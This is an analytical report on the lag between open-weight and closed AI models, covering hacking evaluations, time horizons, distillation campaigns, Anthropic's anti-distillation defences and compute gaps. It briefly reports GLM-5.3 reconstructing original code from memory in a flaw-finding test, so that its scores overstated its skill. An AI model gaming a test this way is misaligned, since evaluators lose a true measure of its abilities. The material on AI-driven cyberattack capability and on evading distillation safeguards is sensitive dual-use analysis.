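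From these figures, Epoch AI concluded that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That lag is counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 had been out since August, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Counted from its release, the lag was only four to five months, in line with AISI's result for short tasks. The rest of the lag built up after that release, as any lag grows between releases.

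Two companies' tests suggest that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was five to eight months behind closed models in hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote in September that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders and has an interest in showing that its rivals' models are risky. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models eight months earlier,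 with GPT-5.2.

Irregular also found a problem that affects other hacking tests. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can show where the planted change is. Such tests are a poor measure of how well any model finds new flaws, because an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean original to remember. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so it is unclear whether the problem makes the lag look longer or shorter.

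By December, at least one open-weight model had matched a closed model from after the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, a lag of about five months. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest range in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did.

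These numbers are too small to show that the open-weight model is better, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would complete at least three of ten attacks in about a third of such tests. But they make a large gap between the two models unlikely. Neither completed the hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done, so the best closed models had again advanced beyond both. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July.

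### Time horizons

Time horizons show how much more work the closed model can do, in hours rather than benchmark points. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates time horizons from a large set of tasks, mostly in software (METR, 2026).

Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind and that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve 4.4 months later, the closed models are 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling ahead:

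ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing by 1.74 gives about 7 hours for an open-weight model at the same date. Opus 4.6 would fail about half of 12-hour tasks and succeed at some longer ones, so the time horizon isn't a sharp limit. Mozilla treats it as one when it summarises its result by saying that either model can do jobs of under eight hours and neither can do jobs of over twelve.

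Progress has since become faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With the same lag, the ratio becomes:

2^(4.4 / 3.6) ≈ 2.33

If the lag stayed at 4.4 months while progress sped up, open-weight models are now improving as fast as closed ones, and an open-weight model would have a time horizon of about 5 hours when the best closed model had one of 12. If instead the ratio between closed and open time horizons stayed at 1.74, the lag would have fallen to 0.8 doublings of 3.6 months each, or 2.9 months. AISI's results favour a steady lag, at least for hacking, because open-weight models were still about as far behind in December as in July. If that continues, a restriction will last no longer than before but will withhold a larger difference in ability.

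Mozilla's own fit is inconsistent with both assumptions. In it, the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would close the gap of 0.8 doublings in about eleven months and then overtake closed ones. Dborin's trend line also implied that open-weight models would overtake closed ones, and it was wrong, so this one deserves little trust too.

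The ratios are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was 2.3 times its central estimate, so the uncertainty about this one model was larger than Mozilla's gap between open and closed models. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

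Lyptus Research estimated the lag in hacking separately, using 291 security tasks. The Decoder reported that time horizons in hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind. That lag is about one doubling, so closed models could complete attacks about twice as long as those open-weight models could complete. The best closed models had time horizons of roughly three hours in early 2026, well below the 12 hours that Mozilla gives for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but the difference is another reason not to apply a general figure to a restriction on hacking.

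### How much a better harness narrows the distance

People who download a model can also improve its harness, the software around it. They can write better instructions, give the model more suitable tools, let it run longer or restart it when it gets stuck. A better harness narrows the gap only if it helps the open-weight model more than the closed one, so a tester has to run both models in both the original and the improved harness. If the improved harness raises a closed model's score from 60% to 70% and an open-weight model's from 40% to 50%, the gap is still 20 points.

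Little published evidence comes from tests of this kind. AISI came closest when it ran all 96 of its short tasks with 50 million tokens per task, compared with at most 12.5 million across five attempts in the main test. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models, so giving every model a larger budget didn't noticeably shorten the lag.

Other results show that the set-up can greatly affect a single model's score. On mathematics tests, CAISI gave the models a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which specifies the answer format. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, which is more than the difference between the best and worst models on those tests. CAISI also tends to get lower scores on SWE-bench Verified than other testers, and thinks this is likely due to its prompts, harness and token limits.

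The largest effect was in the Lyptus study, where raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased its time horizon in hacking from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That 3.4-fold increase is nearly 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months. The open-weight models in the study were 5.7 months behind the closed ones, so an open-weight model that gained as much from the larger budget would have overtaken a closed model limited to the smaller one.

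Nobody has shown that open-weight models gain that much, and GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that extra tokens don't always help. But comparing models under equal conditions is the wrong way to judge a restriction. The company decides what to block by testing its closed model with a certain harness and budget, and an attacker with a downloaded model has no reason to keep to either. The attacker can keep improving the harness for as long as the model is useful, so an open-weight model that falls short of the restricted level at release may reach it some months later with the same weights.

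## Finding what lets open-weight developers catch up

A better harness gets more out of existing weights. At least six things help open-weight developers produce better weights within months of a closed model reaching the same level. What a company can do to slow them depends on which of these matters most, because it can try to stop rivals from distilling its model but can't stop them from reading a published paper.

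| Cause | What would show it at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Models by other developers improve when they adopt the method | The model was as good before anyone published the method |
| Independent rediscovery | Several teams report the same method at about the same time | One team had access to another's work |
| Moving staff | A developer starts using an unpublished method after hiring someone who knew it | Few of its researchers ever worked at a leading company |
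| Cheaper training | The developer reaches the same score with less computing | The same score costs as much as before |
| Larger models | Scores rise with size when the design stays the same | A small model from the same family does as well |
| Distillation | The model does worse when trained without a stronger model's outputs | It does equally well without them |

Several of these usually act at once, and developers seldom publish the comparisons that would separate them.

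### DeepSeek-R1 and learning from checkable answers

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning and that more training of this kind gave better results, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning. DeepSeek matched o1-preview 130 days later with R1, and published the weights and a paper explaining the training.

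In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek mainly used mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests, so a simple program could mark the attempts, and nobody had to write solutions for the model to copy.

The model makes a group of attempts at each problem. The program gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

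advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The right ones earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make text like the two right attempts more likely and text like the other six less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The developer therefore needs many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

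DeepSeek first tried this on its base model, V3, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so for R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start and more training at the end.

Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the method's basic effect on a number puzzle, using a small model and about $30 of computing.

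DeepSeek itself caught up with OpenAI in good part by rediscovering its approach. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, which it had trained in a similar way, on the same day as R1. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind OLMo, had described reinforcement learning with checkable rewards two months earlier. None of them had OpenAI's recipe, but o1-preview had shown everyone that the approach was worth paying for. Lambert suggests in his newsletter Interconnects that followers generally have this advantage, because catching up costs less than inventing the next big step.

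Some American officials suspected copying instead. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that it had trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Even if DeepSeek copied more than that, its published method works, because other teams have since used it to improve their own models.

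The effect of staff changing employers is the hardest to trace. Yang Zhilin, who co-founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Meta, but this doesn't show whether Moonshot used anything he learned there. Hiring from American companies is unlikely to have been the main cause of DeepSeek's progress. Zegart and Johnston (2025), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

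### Kimi K3: a larger model and cheaper training

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1 trillion in Kimi K2 a year earlier. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains how Moonshot kept such a large model affordable.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through only 16 of its 896 small networks, called experts. Processing a token uses an estimated 50 billion weights, less than 2% of the total, so K3 can store much more than K2 without a proportional increase in computation.

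Moonshot also changed how the model keeps track of a long text. In standard attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows as the text gets longer. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as the model reads. In an experimental model from 2025, this design cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster with a million tokens of input. It especially helps agents, which build up long records of tool calls.

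The other main change is in how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the contribution of any one layer. In K3, a layer learns which groups of earlier layers to draw on. A test model with this design matched a standard one while using 20% less computing.

Moonshot put the combined gain over K2, including better data and training recipes, at about 2.5 times as much improvement for the same computing. Using 20% less computing is a 1.25-fold gain, so if the gains multiply, the other changes contributed a factor of about two.

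A 2.5-fold gain in a year is probably ordinary. At that rate, the computing needed for a given result halves about every nine months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that it had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If closed developers still improve at about that rate, Moonshot's efficiency gain kept it from falling further behind but did not bring it closer. Interconnects thought K3 had cut the lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The extra progress must have come from something else, such as a larger training run, better data or distillation. At launch, Moonshot disclosed neither its training data nor its training methods, so outsiders couldn't tell which.

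Much of K3's design came from public research. Kimi Delta Attention resembles Gated DeltaNet, a method published in late 2024, and Alibaba's latest Qwen models use a related design. The idea took about a year and a half to get from a paper into some of the largest models. But closed developers can read the same papers, so a published method shortens the lag only if they already had something as good or choose not to use the new method.

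### Three forms of distillation

Distillation can mean copying a stronger model's answers, but a developer can also use the stronger model to grade answers or write tasks. Suppose a developer wants its model to match a closed model at repairing software, including jobs like fixing the leap-year bug in the library of date functions.

**Answers.** The closed model repairs the library, and the open-weight developer records everything the model writes, including the tool calls and, if possible, the reasoning between them. The developer then trains its own model to predict that text. The record is useful because it shows how to respond when a command fails, which finished code on the internet rarely does.

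**Grades.** The developer's model attempts the repair itself, and the closed model scores the attempt against a list of criteria. The developer uses the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. This helps with qualities that no simple program can score, such as whether an explanation is clear.

An open-weight developer can use a closed model to write training tasks, such as thousands of small libraries, each with a bug and a set of tests. The developer's own model then practises fixing the bugs, and the tests check its fixes. It doesn't train on the closed model's answers, so there is no particular reason for it to stop improving at the closed model's level.

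Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes all three. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
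|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The two largest distillation campaigns mainly targeted tool use and coding. DeepSeek sent Claude grading requests to use it as a source of rewards. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Distillation can therefore begin almost as soon as the public gets access to a model, although the student model still has to be trained afterwards.

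These are Anthropic's figures about its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips. But Just Security notes that OpenAI reported similar conduct by DeepSeek to a US House committee, and that Google found attempts to extract its Gemini models' abilities. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign Anthropic had yet seen.

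### The dispute between governments

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns. The agencies went further than the companies had on how much distillation matters, writing that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy" (quoted by CyberScoop).

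American officials had already raised the general complaint about distillation in July, at a meeting in Chengdu. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official who spoke to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

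The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave figures, and all may have had reasons to favour their own explanation.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. They show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but most of the examples concern smaller, cheaper models. Alibaba researchers, for instance, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. These examples are therefore weak evidence about how a developer gets a model as large as Kimi K3 close to the frontier.

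### What a student can learn from a stronger model

Early research suggested that training on a proprietary model's answers would do little to help developers catch up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and programming, though, the models had gained almost nothing except on tasks that closely resembled their training examples. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

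Later work found much larger gains, at least in reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of training the same base model, Qwen-32B. After large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learned by trial and error, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. It scored 72.6% when it was trained instead on text generated with R1, a stronger model, including worked solutions.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with only 10,750 examples, which they built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

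The two sets of results are compatible. The student models of 2023 were weak and were trained mostly on finished answers. Later students started with much more knowledge and were trained on the reasoning steps as well, so they could learn how to apply that knowledge. Distillation probably works best as an addition to a strong base model, which the developer still has to build.

Distillation also doesn't always work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time.

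### Anthropic's countermeasures and their cost

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which is more valuable for training than its final answers. Anthropic tested this by training student models on records from Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 reports that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%.

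Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's harness sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the service now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed since Claude produced it. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four slightly older models. On several models, Claude can reread a block only for the account that created it or a linked account.

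Anthropic also runs classifiers that block attempts to extract the reasoning, limits accounts that keep trying, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

Ordinary users pay for some of this:

- **Developers have to change working software.** Many harnesses shorten old parts of a long conversation, insert reminders or change the list of tools halfway through a job. Those that edit earlier messages may now get errors. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits.
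- **Some jobs cost more.** A developer can avoid the error by letting the service drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then continues without it and may use significantly more tokens. Switching accounts during a job can also make the next reply slower and more expensive.
- **The classifiers make mistakes.** Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million legitimate ones. Since 24 September, customers have also had to pay for requests that these classifiers block.

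People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything. Anthropic also loses money, since distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that the company gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

The 90 to 99% refers to data taken from Claude, and distillers can turn to other companies' models. Anthropic warned that its effort could be useless if other providers don't build similar defences.

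### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The data that Moonshot and MiniMax collected from Claude could transform the later stages of a model's training, but it could not replace pretraining. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data for the open model Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion. Even 400 billion is less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3's base model.

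Anthropic's experiment suggests that the effect on coding can be substantial. A student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 8.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on summaries. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on the same benchmark. The set-ups differed, so subtracting one number from the other would be misleading, but the two are of the same order. The experiment would be more informative if it included a student trained without any of Claude's outputs.

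MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 each became the leading open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MiniMax may have started from a weaker base model, and both companies may have used other sources that Anthropic couldn't see. But the comparison suggests that how a developer uses copied data matters at least as much as the quantity.

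Interconnects concluded from K3's quality that distillation had contributed relatively little. That is an informed opinion, but a good score can't show where a skill came from. K3 was close to the frontier in tool use, which Moonshot had targeted, and far behind in hacking. We would expect this pattern if distillation had helped a lot, but also if Moonshot had put more of its own effort into tool use.

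The public evidence doesn't support the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese developers' strategy, though the agencies may have unpublished evidence. Distillation more plausibly shortens the lag in coding and tool use by an unknown amount, on top of base models that these developers would have built anyway. It may also shorten the lag in hacking. Anthropic says that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, distilled the hacking skills of leading American models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind in hacking when it came out.

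The October countermeasures may provide a better test. If distillation is the main cause and the countermeasures work across the industry, open-weight models trained after October should fall further behind, first in coding and tool use. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't provide that test, because Moonshot released it only eleven days after Anthropic's announcement and must have done most of the training before then.

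## Judging whether the leading developers can stay ahead

A company that restricts the use of its models for hacking in 2027 will depend on how far open-weight models lag behind that year, so it needs a forecast. The lag could grow if developers who train their models on Claude's outputs lose access to its reasoning, and it could shrink if training keeps getting cheaper. Some researchers expect the lag to shrink towards nothing, some expect it to stay about the same, and others see reasons for it to grow. The record since 2023 best fits a roughly constant lag, though the case for a growing one became stronger during 2026.

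### The Google memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep its lead. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May for the research firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as the memo's author.

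The weights of Meta's LLaMA had leaked in March. Within weeks, hobbyists had run it on a MacBook and a Raspberry Pi, and other groups had turned it into chatbots for $100 to $300 each. Sernau attributed much of this to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has 16.8 million entries. LoRA can express a change to the whole table as the product of a 4,096 by 8 table and an 8 by 4,096 table, which together have 65,536 entries. One person with a gaming graphics card could therefore retrain a model in hours.

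Sernau reasoned that many cheap improvements, accumulated over time, would soon matter more than a head start in size. He thought giant models were slowing Google down, and that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

Sernau's evidence that the free models were about as good was weak. The makers of Vicuna, one of the chatbots, had used GPT-4 to judge the answers, a method Sernau called suspect. In more than half of the comparisons between Koala, another chatbot, and ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference, but ChatGPT could have won most of the comparisons that weren't ties. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found the same year that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned its style but not its knowledge.

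Meta released Llama 2 that July. On four benchmarks of the period, Cloutier and colleagues scored its largest version at 39.9 points and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. LoRA had made it cheap to adapt existing weights, but producing strong ones was still expensive. The open-weight models that came close to the frontier in 2026 were very large, like Kimi K3. But Sernau was right that anyone a closed developer turned away could pick a free model instead, which matters for restrictions.

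### Three eras of catching up

SemiAnalysis made a more careful case in August 2026 that the lead is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that a closed developer jumps ahead at the start of each era, and others then work out what it did. They used benchmarks from each era to measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from that era, and concluded that the time had halved with each new era.

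| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, to July 2024.

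Three eras give only two comparisons, and both depend on which models one picks. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests. If GPT-5.2 represents the agent era, the gap fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of 29% rather than a halving. For the early era, one could also pair DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. That gap is already shorter than the one for the reasoning era.

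The choice of scale matters as much. On Raschka's index, the original DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days (4.3 months). SemiAnalysis scored the same model 12.1 points short of a match, so it counted the catch-up from the May update instead. By Raschka's figure, catching up took slightly longer in the agent era than in the reasoning era.

Closed developers also sped up. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the leading developers released a model every 213 days on average in the early era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4 releases in the early era, 2.2 in the reasoning era, and 2.9 or 3.6 in the agent era, depending on the pair. Open-weight developers took less time to match the first model of each new era, but by then the leaders had released about as many newer models as before, or more.

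The trend would also be hard to continue. Another halving would cut the time to about 2.4 months, less than the three months Epoch AI takes as a plausible length for a training run. A follower could catch up that quickly only if it had started training before the closed model came out. This happens when several companies pursue the same idea, as they did with reasoning, but nobody can count on it.

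### A constant lag

In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts overblown talk of convergence with closed models. He estimated that the gap was about six months and holding steady. He thought that by far the most likely future was for the best open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind, as their developers keep distilling the newest closed models and closed developers move on to more valuable tasks.

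Lambert was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, given how much more the leaders could spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with less money stay so close. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with a tenth of the computing power can make up the difference only through something that helps it much more than it helps the leader.

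Followers probably can't catch up by inventing better methods, because testing them takes computing and the leaders have more of it. The leaders also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy methods that followers publish. Distillation favors followers because it mostly runs from the stronger model to the weaker one. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that it might reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not by the full factor of ten.

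A simple calculation shows why a large difference in computing can produce a lag of only months. Let effective computing be the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If effective computing grows by the same factor every year on both sides, then:

lag in years = log(computing ratio / follower's extra efficiency) / log(yearly growth factor)

Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the computing needed for a given result also halves every eight months, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, and effective computing grows about 11-fold. A follower with a tenth of Anthropic's computing would then be 11 months behind. If distillation makes the follower's computing three times as effective, Anthropic's advantage in effective computing falls from 10-fold to 3.3-fold, and the lag falls to six months.

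The close match with Lambert's six months is partly luck, because Anthropic's spending also pays for serving customers and "several-fold" could mean two or five. But under the formula, the lag can stay constant while both sides spend more and more, because it depends on the ratio between them and on how fast they grow. If the computing ratio doubled to twenty, the lag would rise from six months to a little over nine.

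The record mostly supports this forecast. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. AISI found about the same lag in hacking in December 2026 as in July. Individual releases vary a lot, so "constant" here means that the lag has no clear trend. After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert himself lowered his estimate in Interconnects to perhaps three to five months.

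### Computing power and a widening lead

The strongest reason to expect a wider lead is that American companies are building far more data centres than Chinese developers can. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there.

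The estimate for Horinger is about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger had roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. On 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed that site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 141,000 H100 equivalents for early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

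Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts total American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. The ratio may grow. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and doubt that it can catch up by 2030. Chinese developers can make up some of the shortfall by renting or smuggling American chips.

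Interconnects notes that Chinese developers have also had less customer demand to serve, so they can put more of their computing into training, although Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3. Once a model's weights are public, other companies can serve it too. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

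Open-weight models can also come from American companies. Reflection, an American start-up that set out to build them, is one of the companies using Colossus 2. A single American developer with enough computing power could shorten the lag even if every Chinese developer fell behind.

Closed developers can also widen their lead by holding back their best models. Before release, a model can help its developer with research, and nobody outside can distil it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic, they count 114 days from mid-February 2026, when they assume Mythos finished training, to the release of Fable. These two cases give no sign that developers are holding models back for longer, though two are too few to show a trend.

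AI-assisted research may matter more in future. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Globaia reports that METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that progress there had roughly doubled. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Whether this widens the lead depends on who speeds up. Moonshot's researchers can use coding agents too, including Moonshot's own. If everyone's progress doubled in speed, a six-month lag would shrink to three months. If only the leaders' progress doubled in speed, the lag would grow from six months to nine after one year and fifteen after two. No such growth had appeared by December 2026, but a change that METR measured in October would barely have had time to show.

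### Capability, customers and revenue

A developer can lose customers to cheaper models while its own models stay ahead, because most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. OpenRouter's figures overstate the shift, since most people who use Claude don't go through it. But Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

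Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it. They estimated that Anthropic had added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of its programming agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Sernau, by contrast, had expected customers to abandon restricted models once free ones were comparable.

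Revenue affects later capability because it pays for computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Interconnects argues that strong open-weight models cut into closed developers' profits and make investors less willing to fund them, leaving less money for the next model. If so, open-weight developers could slow progress at the frontier without improving their own models.

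Market share is a poor guide to whether a restriction on hacking will work, because an attacker needs only one copy of a capable model, no matter how many companies subscribe to a better one.

### Who will keep releasing strong weights

The lag depends on what developers choose to publish as well as what they can build, and several have changed their minds about what to publish. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. Meta championed open weights in 2024, then moved towards keeping its next models closed, though it planned to "eventually" offer open versions. Its Muse Spark 1.1 was among the closed models in Interconnects' July 2026 ranking.

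Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed, but in July it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. In November of the same year, it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

Other developers were still releasing the weights of their models. The French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

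Developers earn nothing directly from giving weights away, so they need other income to cover training. Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers, and they still earn money when customers run open-weight models on those computers. Mistral sells its models and services to businesses. Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to its own service, and its licence lets it require large companies that host Kimi K3 to make an agreement with it.

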